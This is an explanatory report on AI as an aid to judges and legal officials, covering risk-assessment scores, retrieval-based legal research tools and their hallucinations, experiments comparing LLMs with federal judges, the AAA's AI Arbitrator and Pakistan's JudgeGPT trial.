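# AI as an assistant to human decision-makers in law: efficiency, safety and access to justice

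## What does it mean for AI to assist a legal decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) assists a legal decision when software supplies information, a draft, a score or a recommendation and a person then decides. These decision aids vary widely in their technology, from a points table that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date to a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes text in answer to a request. Judicial bodies that accept these tools tend to require that judges remain responsible for decisions. The Canadian Judicial Council, for example, holds that AI cannot replace a judge's exclusive responsibility for deciding, as the law firm Torys reports in *AI will not be judging you*.

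### Who decides

A trial judge decides what happened based on the evidence, applies the law to those facts, and explains the result. Tribunal members do similar work in specialized fields such as immigration. In common-law countries such as England, the United States and India, a judge's ruling also becomes a rule for later cases with similar facts. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) centers its case against automating judges on this law-making role.

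Officials often decide a matter before any judge or tribunal sees it. They determine who receives a benefit and who counts as a refugee, and the law gives them much more discretion in some decisions than in others. *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning* (Zeleznikow, 2023) gives two Australian examples. The age pension depends on being at least 67 and having an income under a set threshold. Refugee status is an all-or-nothing decision on which the applicant's life may depend. Lawyers do not decide cases, but they advise clients whether to sue, defend or settle. Since most disputes settle before trial, a lawyer's advice is often the last legal judgment anyone makes about the dispute.

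The common metaphor of AI as a co-pilot overstates its role in these jobs. An airline's co-pilot is a qualified pilot who can land the plane alone, while a decision aid has no authority to decide anything. English judges have a product of that name, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, as Local Government Lawyer noted in *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. Cofone (2021), in *AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, separates tasks from roles. A judge can give a machine the task of estimating whether an offender will reoffend and still hold the role of judge. How much of that role the judge keeps depends on which tasks are delegated.

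### The ladder of assistance

Decision aids range from search through transcription, summary, drafting, scoring and recommendation to the automatic decision, which is no longer assistance. A hypothetical eviction case shows what each leaves to the judge. A landlord claims two months' unpaid rent, $2,400, and asks the court for possession of an apartment. The tenant has no lawyer. She says the heating failed in January, she texted the landlord about it, and she has since paid $500 in cash. Suppose local law requires 14 days' written notice before a landlord sues and reduces the rent due on a home without heat. The landlord gave notice on March 3 and filed the case 11 days later, on March 14.

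A search tool finds the statute on notice and some earlier cases about heating. The judge still reads them, works out which apply and does everything else. Even here, the user's knowledge matters. Lee's *Seven key insights* reports that Sir Colin Birss, a senior English judge, considers AI handy for recalling something forgotten but "a poor and unsafe tool" for questions whose correct answer the user could not recognize. A judge who hears evictions every week would notice if the search had missed the 14-day rule, but the tenant, using the same tool at home, would not.

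Transcription software turns the hearing into text and leaves the judge to check it. Checking is dull, but it can matter. If the software renders a tenant's payment of "five hundred" as "one hundred", the transcript overstates the tenant's debt by $400.

When the software writes a summary, it starts to select what the judge sees. It reduces the lease, the rent ledger and sixty text messages to one page, and if that page omits the January message about the heating, the judge has to open the file to find it. Guidance given to English judges in October 2025 requires them to review the evidence directly and treat AI as a secondary aid, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025).

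AI can help with drafting after the judge has decided or before. Birss, now Chancellor of the High Court, has described judges who write their judgment in the normal way and then use AI to suggest edits that make it anonymous, which they can accept or reject, as New Law Journal reported in *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). In the eviction case, the software might instead write the possession order and the reasons for it before the judge decides. The judge keeps full power to change the draft but now has to notice what it omits, here the three missing days of notice. The guidelines of the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, rule out AI for now both for deciding and for preparing reasons, on the ground that AI does not reason about the particular case before the court, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission records in *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use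 of AI*.

A score might show a 30% chance that this tenant would miss an installment if the judge let her repay over six months. The judge first has to decide whether that number is relevant to the case, and then how much risk is too much. The number is irrelevant to the question of notice, because the landlord sued too early regardless of how reliable the tenant is.

A recommendation combines those judgments into one line, such as "grant possession". The judge can follow it or override it by deciding differently. At the highest level of automation, the software issues the order itself, and no judge looks at the case unless the tenant appeals. Valvoda and colleagues describe one such proposal, in which software would replace judges in the lower courts and senior judges would hear the appeals. Cofone maintains that a human is always in the loop because people design, select and oversee the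 software. That is true of the system, but it is little help to the tenant because none of those people has read her text messages.

The ladder describes only formal power. A judge who signs every draft after ten seconds is close to the top in practice. Cofone argues that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without giving due weight to other evidence, makes it harder to distinguish using AI from being replaced by it. Some people instead ignore a tool once they have seen it err, so they get no benefit from it.

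### How risk scores and retrieval systems work

A risk assessment tool is a statistical formula that turns facts about a defendant into an estimated chance of missing court or being rearrested. American judges use one of them, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when they set conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. Its developers drew on about 750,000 past cases from 300 jurisdictions. They used logistic regression, a method that estimates how far each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome, and rounded the results to make scoring easier, as Stanford Law School (2019) set out. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for missing court:

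| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

A 30-year-old man might have another charge pending (1 point), one misdemeanor conviction (1) and one missed court date last year (2), with no other record. His total of 4 points converts to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A score can be read as a probability once someone counts how many of the people who received it missed court. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports these rates for 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico. About 11% of defendants with a score of 1 missed court, compared with about 30% of those with a 4 and 45% of those with a 6.

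A separate table turns the scores into recommended conditions. Each local court system writes its own table, based on policy rather than statistics. The man's record also gives him a 4 on the scale for new arrests, and in Bernalillo County the recommendation for that pair of scores is release under the third of four levels of supervision. In 2023 the county's courts relabeled the most restrictive category, previously "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions", because nobody had intended the tool to recommend detention.

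Suppose the missed court date belongs to another man with the same name. Without it, the defendant's total falls to 2 and his score to 3. About 24% of defendants in the county with that score missed court, so the clerical error raised his estimated probability from 24% to 30%. It also raised the recommended supervision from level two to level three. Nobody could discover the error by watching whether he comes to court, because he will probably come whether the true probability of missing court is 24% or 30%.

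The probability attached to a risk score can also become inaccurate for all defendants at once. In 2022 New Mexico's Supreme Court required extra status hearings for defendants who were not in custody, which gave them more dates to miss. The share who missed a date rose from 19.7% before the pandemic to 33.5% after it, an increase that Severson and Ferguson attribute mainly to the new hearings. The same score presumably then corresponded to a higher risk, although the defendants had not changed.

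By itself, an LLM answers from patterns it retained in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a closed-book exam, in which a model asked about an obscure case may give a realistic but wrong year. Retrieval-augmented generation is more like an open-book exam. The system converts the user's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares that list with the lists for documents in a chosen collection. It then gives the LLM the question and the text of the closest matches, and the LLM writes an answer that draws on both.

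Either step can fail. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a commercial research product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The product returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*, which a different judge had decided. It probably did so because the case involved a man named Luther and its text used the word "judge" repeatedly. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have been misled. The answer was a hallucination, a false statement that an LLM presents as fact. Magesh and colleagues also count any answer that wrongly claims a source supports it.

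Similar wording also does not show whether a document is still good law. The same product answered a question about abortion using a standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes this as the characteristic fault of legal tools with retrieval, which tend to cite real but outdated or incomplete documents, whereas earlier tools invented citations. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, the errors included misapplied legal tests and statements credited to the wrong document, and the estimated hallucination rate was between 8% and 29%.

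Users can introduce errors too. The tenant might ask which law cancels her rent because the heating is broken, when the law in the example only reduces it. An LLM may accept the false premise and build on it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) identifies this danger for self-represented litigants, who have no lawyer and may not know enough law to notice the mistake.

The typical error of an LLM is a wrong statement, which a reader can refute in a single case by opening the source and understanding it. A wrong probability shows up only in the records of many cases. Human review, in which a person checks a machine's output before it takes effect and has the power to change it, therefore requires different work for each kind of tool. A judge can verify the facts that went into a risk score, but verifying a probability of 30% takes a statistician and several years of court data.

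### From expert systems to LLM assistants

Computer assistance for legal decisions is decades older than LLMs. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built legal expert systems, programs that store the law as rules of the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN this follows". Zeleznikow cites TAXMAN (1977) and a 1986 program that encoded the British Nationality Act. The notice question in the eviction case would suit such a system well, because it can be written as "IF the landlord sued fewer than 14 days after giving notice, THEN the claim fails". The system would not suit the question of whether an apartment with one working heater is "without heat", because a person has to interpret those words before the program can apply the rule.

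Other researchers tried to model reasoning from precedent. Hypo, a 1988 program, compared cases by their similarities and differences. Programs of this type often relied on features that people had extracted by hand. Valvoda and colleagues attribute the systems' limited spread to this manual work. People had to prepare the input and keep the rules current, and in a common-law country any new decision can change the law.

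Machine learning reduced the hand-coding by extracting patterns from past cases. Zeleznikow attributes its late arrival in law to the data, because legal records are often imprecise and rest more on value judgments than on measurements. But as Cofone points out, people find it harder to predict what a program will do when it has derived its own rules from data.

LLMs then let lawyers ask questions in ordinary language. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant sellers of legal research in the United States, introduced assistants with retrieval in late 2023. More recent work gives the LLM some control over the search. *Legal-R1* (2026) presents an agent that gathers evidence in several rounds, whereas standard legal models answer in a single turn.

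### Access to justice

Developers built the early expert systems mainly for lawyers. Much of the current interest concerns people who have no lawyer. Access to justice is people's practical ability to learn their rights, bring or defend a claim and get a fair decision at a cost they can afford. Delay, expense and distance from a court reduce it.

The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes but not to people in civil court, such as tenants facing eviction. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), an independent nonprofit that Congress established in 1974, is the largest funder of civil legal aid and supports 129 local organizations. A family of four qualifies for help from these organizations in 2026 if its income is $41,250 or less, according to LSC's *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026).

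The Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027* reports that low-income Americans receive inadequate legal help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. The organizations LSC funds turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year. Of those they help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or brief services.

The 92% figure predates the budget request. It comes from a 2021 survey for the Legal Services Corporation's *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022) and covers problems that substantially affected people's lives. The 2017 edition put the unmet share at 86% of the problems people reported, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Justice Gap Research*, but the two editions counted different things, so it is risky to infer a trend.

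The 49% figure covers people who asked for help and did not get it, while the 92% figure also includes people who never asked. In the 2021 survey, low-income Americans sought legal help for only a quarter of their substantial problems, and 46% of those who had let a problem go without seeking help mentioned worries about cost. Software that lets legal aid lawyers take more cases could help the applicants they now turn away, but it would do little for a tenant who never contacts them. A public chatbot might reach that tenant.

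The need for legal help extends above the income limit. Middle-class Americans, who make up 52% of adults, would almost certainly not get a free lawyer either, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026). Housing is the most common subject of the cases that legal aid takes. It accounted for 35.7% of the more than 771,000 cases that organizations funded by the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) closed in 2025, according to the LSC's *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence*. The LSC has asked Congress for $2.14 billion, about four times its 2026 funding of $540 million, to serve every eligible applicant it now turns away. The White House has proposed ending the LSC's grants. This shortage of legal help helps explain the appeal of cheap software.

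The case for AI as an assistant is that it saves time, keeps decisions sound because a person still makes them, and widens access to justice. Each claim needs its own measure. The net time saved is the drafting time saved minus the time spent checking the draft. Soundness has to be assessed in the final decision of the judge or official, which may be better or worse than the tool's output. Access widens if, for example, a tenant learns of a 14-day rule in time to raise it in court, which the number of chatbot users does not show.

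## Why should a human decide if a model follows the law more consistently?

In two experiments, large language models applied the law more consistently than US federal judges did. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave LLMs case files that other scholars had written to test judges. Their results challenge a common argument that a person should stay in charge because a person decides better.

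### Two tests against federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a study by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 federal judges each decided an appeal in a war crimes case. A senior military officer had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether that offense requires "specific direction", meaning help aimed at the crimes themselves and not just at the army's war effort.

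Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half the judges received an earlier decision holding that specific direction is unnecessary, which supported upholding the conviction. The other half received one holding that it is necessary, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later attitude has little to do with whether he aided the crimes, so a judge who decides by the stated legal rule alone, known as formalism, should ignore it.

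The judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no statistically significant effect on them. Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case and found that precedent affected its decisions and sympathy did not. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 of those runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite result to the one they chose, which GPT-4o never did.

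GPT-4o did not always follow precedent, however. Posner and Saran's regression implies that it still upheld the conviction about three-quarters of the time when the precedent called for reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward affirming lower courts. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully depart from it.

Sympathy had some effect on newer models in four of the eight runs where the model could read the full file. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents, and Posner and Saran suggest that these summaries removed the cues about the defendant's character. That explanation is doubtful, because the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

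Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) uses a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving. A court had already valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as the file presented it, capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

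The answer depended on where she had sued. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. They created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the location of the accident and which party seemed more deserving. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and both people lived in the other, so the Wyoming and South Dakota courts should have reached opposite results.

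An "error" was any result other than the one this design treated as legally correct. GPT-5 made none in 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, reached the correct result 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the model or the judges. GPT-5 had probably not memorized the answers. When Posner and Saran asked it where the materials came from, it sometimes credited Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who was not involved.

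Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and five of the six other models scored between 50% and 92%. The sixth, GPT-4.1, scored 50% because it always chose the state where the two people lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. A Wyoming court that relied on it would have decided these cases consistently but wrongly.

The 52% figure somewhat exaggerates the judges' failings. Of the 61 judges, 48 received the South Dakota version, which judges found harder. They followed Wyoming's rule in 10 of 13 cases and South Dakota's standard in 22 of 48. If the two courts had equal weight, as they did in the model's runs, the judges' rate would be about 61%. Judges in real cases also have clerks, colleagues and more time. Both experiments tested how well judges and models apply the law when given settled facts and the relevant legal sources. They did not test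 whether either can tell which witness is lying.

### When is a departure from the law an error?

Of the judges' 29 errors, 26 came under South Dakota's standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that all 26 were really errors. The standard tells a court to consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centered. South Dakota's cases favored the law of the parties' shared home state, but the legal materials allow exceptions. One judge chose Kansas partly because the parties had rented the car and the plaintiff had been treated there. Another judge could weigh those facts differently without either judge breaking the law.

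Discretion does not excuse all 26 decisions. Fourteen of these judges reasoned that the driver and the plaintiff had no home state in common because the driver had moved to another state after the accident, but the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. If only those 14 decisions and the three Wyoming departures count as errors, the judges' success rate rises from 52% to 72%. If every South Dakota decision was permissible, it rises to 95%. The size of the model's advantage therefore depends on how much freedom the standard gives judges, which is a legal question that the experiment cannot settle.

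Some judges may have departed from the law deliberately, though the evidence for this is weak. Posner and Saran suggest that judges disliked limiting the compensation of a badly injured woman. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of decisions, when the law required it in 46%. The two who refused to apply Kansas law in Wyoming both cited a public policy exception. But the pattern is not statistically significant, and nine of the South Dakota judges made the opposite error, imposing a cap that should not have applied under the study's design.

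Legal realists hold that judges weigh justice and consequences as well as rules, and many realists think judges should. This view is plausible when a judge reads a flexible standard in favor of full compensation, but it is harder to defend when an appeal judge votes to free a man because he later expressed regret.

Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that GPT-4o was a better judge than the professionals in the war crimes case. Law students had taken the same test, and the model decided much as they did. If the model is a better judge, they argue, then so are the students, which few people would accept. This inference is weak because experienced judges may be better than students at most of the job and still be worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant.

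### Discretion and the growth of the law

One argument for a human decision-maker, made by law professor Rebecca Crootof in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), is that a judge can see when a rule would cause an injustice that its makers did not foresee. Judges' decisions in such cases also change the law over time. Crootof cites an experiment in which programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. For the same driving data, programs that followed the letter of the law issued an average of about 500 tickets, while programs that followed its intent issued an average of 1.5.

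The Kansas damages cap shows how judges can change the law. In 2019, after the federal judges had taken the test, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the right to a jury trial. A court that only applied existing law would have kept enforcing it. But the Kansas court acted openly and gave reasons that later courts could follow, whereas a trial judge who avoids a cap by misreading a date does not develop the law.

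The argument from discretion depends on judges usually improving on the law when they depart from it, and the war crimes results are evidence against that. Better models have also weakened part of the argument. Crootof wrote in 2019 that AI could apply unambiguous rules but was poorly suited to vague standards. GPT-5 has since applied South Dakota's standard in the way most favorable to South Dakota's precedents all 100 times it was tested.

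However, better models have not become more willing to depart from the law. Two of Meta's Llama models avoided the damages cap somewhat as the judges did, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Instructing a model to look beyond the law may not change this. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the war crimes appeal as a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and added policy reasons for doing so. They suspect that LLMs learn an idealized picture of judging from published opinions, which rarely mention sympathy or other outside influences. A developer might eventually train a model to show mercy, but would then be deciding when courts should depart from the law.

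Paar (2026), a public law researcher at the University of Graz, holds that no amount of improvement will make AI an adequate judge, because its failings come from a difference in kind between human and machine intelligence. On this view, test scores cannot settle whether AI should judge. A critic could reply that nobody can inspect a human judge's thinking either. Appeal courts work from the result and the stated reasons, and an LLM can supply both.

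### Reasons a party can contest

A losing party needs reasons to know what to appeal. Some legal software learns from past cases to predict who will win a new one, but gives no reasons. Its supporters hope that judges who see the predictions will decide more consistently.

Bex and Prakken explain in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* why a prediction alone should not influence a judge. Suppose that 80% of people with an Italian first name are Italian. If you know only that a man is called Giovanni, it is reasonable to put the chance that he is Italian at 80%. If you then learn that his surname is Dutch, the 80% no longer applies. Similarly, a judge always knows more about a case than its predicted outcome.

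In the eviction example from the previous section, a program might predict that the landlord will win, and such predictions might be right 80% of the time. But the judge knows that this landlord sued three days too early. The 80% describes a large group of cases, most of which presumably had proper notice, so it is no guide to what a reasonable judge would do in this one. Bex and Prakken conclude that only an explanation in legal terms could help the judge. Programs that only link words in a case file to outcomes cannot provide one.

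Bex and Prakken allow an exception. If research showed that judges who always followed the predictions made fewer mistakes overall, there would be no reason in principle not to follow them in a legal system whose only goal was to reduce its total number of errors. They compare such a system to a bank, which wants to reduce its total losses on loans, while each customer wants the bank to consider her own circumstances. They think most court procedures are designed to do justice in the individual case, so following predictions would require a major change in legal thinking.

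This contrast is less sharp than it seems, because a tenant also benefits from a lower chance of a wrong decision. She might reasonably prefer a procedure that errs in 5% of cases to one that errs in 15%. But she could still justifiably complain if the judge noticed the three missing days and ignored them for the sake of a lower overall error rate.

LLMs weaken this argument considerably because they can write reasons. Posner and Saran judged GPT-5's short opinions clear and accurate in every case, and a party could challenge those opinions on appeal as she would a judge's. A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, but the same is true of people. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it apparently influenced them. An appeal court can check whether the stated reasons justify the result, whoever or whatever wrote them.

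### Accountability and legitimacy

Someone has to answer for a wrong decision. Appeal courts can reverse a human judge, and the public has some influence over who becomes a judge through appointments or elections. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept judgment by a machine they had no such influence over.

Errors by software can also spread further. Crootof writes that a human judge's mistake affects mainly the parties to the case, whereas a flaw in a widely used AI judge could affect every case it decides. Someone who hacked such a system could control its decisions completely, which is hard to do to a human judge through threats or bribes. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but each would still be repeated across many cases.

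Naming a person as the decision-maker helps only if that person controls the decision. Crootof warns that the human in a human-AI system may become a figurehead, and a scapegoat when something goes wrong. Better models do not solve this problem, because control requires time, information and a willingness to disagree, which the court has to provide for.

The argument from legitimacy is that people are more likely to accept and obey a decision when they consider the decision-maker legitimate. Crootof cites a study by Martin and Waldman in which people rated legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But where the data came from mattered far more than who or what made the decision. Notifying people of the automation removed the loss of legitimacy, and so did adding human oversight. This is modest support for human judges, and attitudes may shift as people get used to machine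 decisions.

One version of the dignity argument, which does not depend on surveys, holds that a court owes a person who may lose her home a hearing before someone who can understand what that loss means. If she has such a right, a more accurate model would not satisfy it, and a human judge who signs the order without reading her messages might not either.

### How software could freeze the law

Crootof is especially concerned about what she calls technological-legal lock-in. When a court system turns its rules and procedures into software, they become harder to change. Staff build their work around the program, replacing it costs money, and groups that benefit from it lobby to keep it. The choices built into the program are also less visible than those in a statute, so fewer people think to challenge them.

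Training on past decisions adds to the problem. Crootof gives the example of an Amazon program for screening job applicants, which learned to penalize women because the company's past successful candidates had mostly been men. A court's program could preserve old attitudes in the same way unless the court paid to retrain it regularly. Crootof notes that the law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed replacing AI judges every three years as legal values change.

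A human reviewer might not correct a program's results when shifting social norms have made them unfair. Courts would expect reviewers to override the program in unusual cases, but a shift in norms makes its results unfair in ordinary cases too. A reviewer who sees the same result every day may come to regard it as normal.

Lock-in can also be useful, because a society may want to make some protections hard to remove, as constitutions do, and software could help. But whoever writes the software then gains power over later generations, and at present that is often a company with its own interests.

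Modern LLMs reduce one part of this risk. A court that relies on retrieval can add a new statute to the document collection without rewriting a program, and GPT-5 applied whichever state's law was relevant to the case. The harder problem is that if software decided every trial exactly by existing law, new law would have to come from legislatures and appeal courts. That might be acceptable while people sit on the appeal courts and enough cases reach them. It would be much more worrying if the appeal judges also relied on software trained on their own past decisions.

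### Inconsistency, delay and consent

Defenders of machine decisions can reply that these arguments compare software with an ideal judge, while real judges vary from one another and from day to day. Crootof, who opposes replacing judges, cites a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana which found that judges gave longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win. No theory of judicial discretion justifies that difference. Research on bail, which a later section covers, also finds that judges make predictable mistakes.

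This reply is strong against anyone who assumes that a judge's departures from the law are wise, but it is a weaker argument for software, because a program can apply the same wrong rule to everyone, as GPT-4.1 did in Wyoming. Researchers have also found that some models are inconsistent and can give different answers when asked the same legal question twice.

Delay is a separate reason to consider machine decisions. Judges are expensive, take years to train and can hear only so many cases. A tenant who waits a year for a fair hearing about broken heating may spend another winter without heat. A machine decision the next day could serve her better, even if it were somewhat worse than a judge's. That depends on how much worse it is and whether she could get a mistake corrected.

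The parties could agree to let software decide their dispute, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. This would aim to keep the speed of automated decisions without forcing anyone to accept a machine's judgment. Crootof describes a design of this type from a 2019 press report about Estonia, where software would make the first decision on contract claims of up to €7,000. Posner and Saran also imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that depend on the mechanical application of rules, subject to human review.

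This proposal meets several of the objections. Consent makes the decision more legitimate, and an appeal gives the loser access to human discretion and to someone accountable for the final result. Appeal judges would also continue to develop the law. If most parties accepted the first decision, human judges would have more time for the remaining cases.

Consent to a machine's decision means less when the alternatives are poor. A landlord could put a clause agreeing to machine decisions in every lease, and a tenant who needed the apartment would sign it. A court could also make human hearings so slow that few people could wait for one. Consent would be more convincing if people gave it after the dispute had begun and could get a human hearing in a reasonable time.

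The right of appeal has a similar weakness. Someone who has never heard of the 14-day notice rule cannot tell that the software overlooked it, so she may not appeal a decision that a judge would reverse at once. An appeal in which a judge decides the whole case afresh offers full protection but brings back some of the delay. If the judge only looks for obvious errors, most machine decisions will stand, and the human role will be much smaller than a right of appeal suggests.

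### If AI cannot judge, can it safely assist?

Rejecting AI judges does not establish that AI should be limited to assisting human ones, though many people draw that conclusion. If a model cannot understand a tenant's circumstances well enough to decide her case, it may also fail to identify which of her messages belong in a summary, and the judge will correct the failure only if she notices it. Bex and Prakken's argument has the same implication, since having a judge read a prediction that should not decide a case does not make it useful evidence.

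Crootof argues that combining people and software can magnify the faults of both. If some judges follow the software and others ignore it, decisions could become less predictable than before.

Suppose each judge in the car accident case had received GPT-5's answer before deciding. Judges who always accepted it would have applied the law as consistently as the model, but they would have given up the discretion that was supposed to justify their role. Judges who used that discretion to reject the answer whenever they disliked the damages cap would have lost the consistency. Ideally, judges would accept the correction when they had misread a date and reject it when they had a good legal reason. Experiments on assisted judges could test whether people can do this reliably, but neither of Posner and Saran's studies included such judges.

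The risk is smaller when software transcribes or searches than when it prepares the decision itself, so the objection is not a reason to consider all assistance unsafe.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large provider of private dispute resolution, offers a system close to the boundary between assistance and decision. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private arbitrator decide their dispute instead of a court. The AAA launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that rest on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the limit to documents excludes cases that depend on witness testimony or credibility.

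The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries. The software then produces a timeline and an account of the main issues, which the parties can comment on. After that, it works only with the human arbitrator. It analyzes each issue, takes the arbitrator's feedback and drafts the decision, called an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if needed and issues the final award.

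The parties never see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft. They can correct a misstatement of their case, but they can correct a mistake in the reasoning only if it survives into the final award. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting errors. It also says the system learned from the AAA's past construction awards, so Crootof's concern about old decisions shaping new ones applies here too.

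The AAA's system formally counts as assistance, because a person can change every word of the draft before the award takes effect. But it resembles a system where a machine decides first and a human hears the appeal, except that a person reviews every draft without an appeal being filed, and the parties cannot argue against the draft. The AAA describes the result as "100% human judgment", but the share of drafts that arbitrators substantially change, and their reasons, would be better evidence of how much judgment they exercise.

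The AAA reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It gave the same figures in October 2025, before the system launched, and attributed them to early testing. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026.

The AAA has also said that case times can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the reduction is about 44%, well above the 20–25% that the AAA advertises. Neither figure measures whether the awards are correct.

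Construction companies are a favorable group for such a test because they often have lawyers and can refuse the system. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to eventually extend the system to consumer and employment disputes. Consent is less meaningful in those disputes if a customer or employee has to accept the company's standard contract. Disputes about how an employer treated someone are also more likely to depend on which witness is telling the truth.

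Courts have begun to hear complaints that arbitrators rely too heavily on AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, which did not involve the AAA's system, a party asked a US court to decide whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision has since set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious sign of it, such as an invented case. Parties who could compare the software's draft with the final award would have some evidence, but the AAA's procedure keeps the draft from them.

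## How many more cases can courts resolve with AI assistance?

The largest test of AI assistance for judges took place in Pakistan, where researchers gave an LLM assistant to more than a thousand trial judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) estimate that a typical level of exposure to the tool raised the number of cases a district resolved by 6.3%. The trial provides convincing evidence that training gets judges to use such a tool, but weaker evidence that they resolved more cases because of it.

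### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales, and its trial courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024. The researchers worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and draws on 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. For each request, the system finds the ten passages whose keywords match best and passes them to the model. The model's answer has footnotes that link to the original text.

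The 1,559 judges who enrolled made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges and served in 118 districts. The researchers assigned them to three groups at random:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work | 487 judges in March–April 2024, 492 in September–October 2024, 218 in February–April 2025 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |
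| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |

Comparing the general-training group with the control group shows the effect of access alone, and comparing the two groups with access shows what targeted training adds. The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project.

Mehmood and colleagues surveyed the judges before the course and about three months after it, and logged every use of JudgeGPT. They also collected about 4,000 opinions that the judges wrote before and after the course. They took figures on case output and appeals from official yearbooks covering each district from 2021 to 2024.

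### How the judges used it

After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, about four times as many as judges with general training. This is the trial's most reliable result, because the trial logged prompts automatically and randomly assigned individual judges to each type of training. Some of the early use was homework that the targeted course required. But the gap kept widening after the course ended, so homework explains only part of it.

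The number of judges and other account holders who logged in at least once a month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and fell to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 accounts. Some judges may have moved to newer commercial chatbots. Even in the control group, 55% of those who answered the later survey said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week.

The course encouraged judges to use JudgeGPT to improve text they had already written and to summarize documents they pasted in. It discouraged open-ended legal questions, because the answers are more likely to contain hallucinations and take more work to verify. According to the logs, targeted training increased the encouraged uses and reduced open-ended questions. Open-ended questions still accounted for about 40% of the average user's conversations, compared with 17% for improving text, 15% for writing new text and 4% for summaries.

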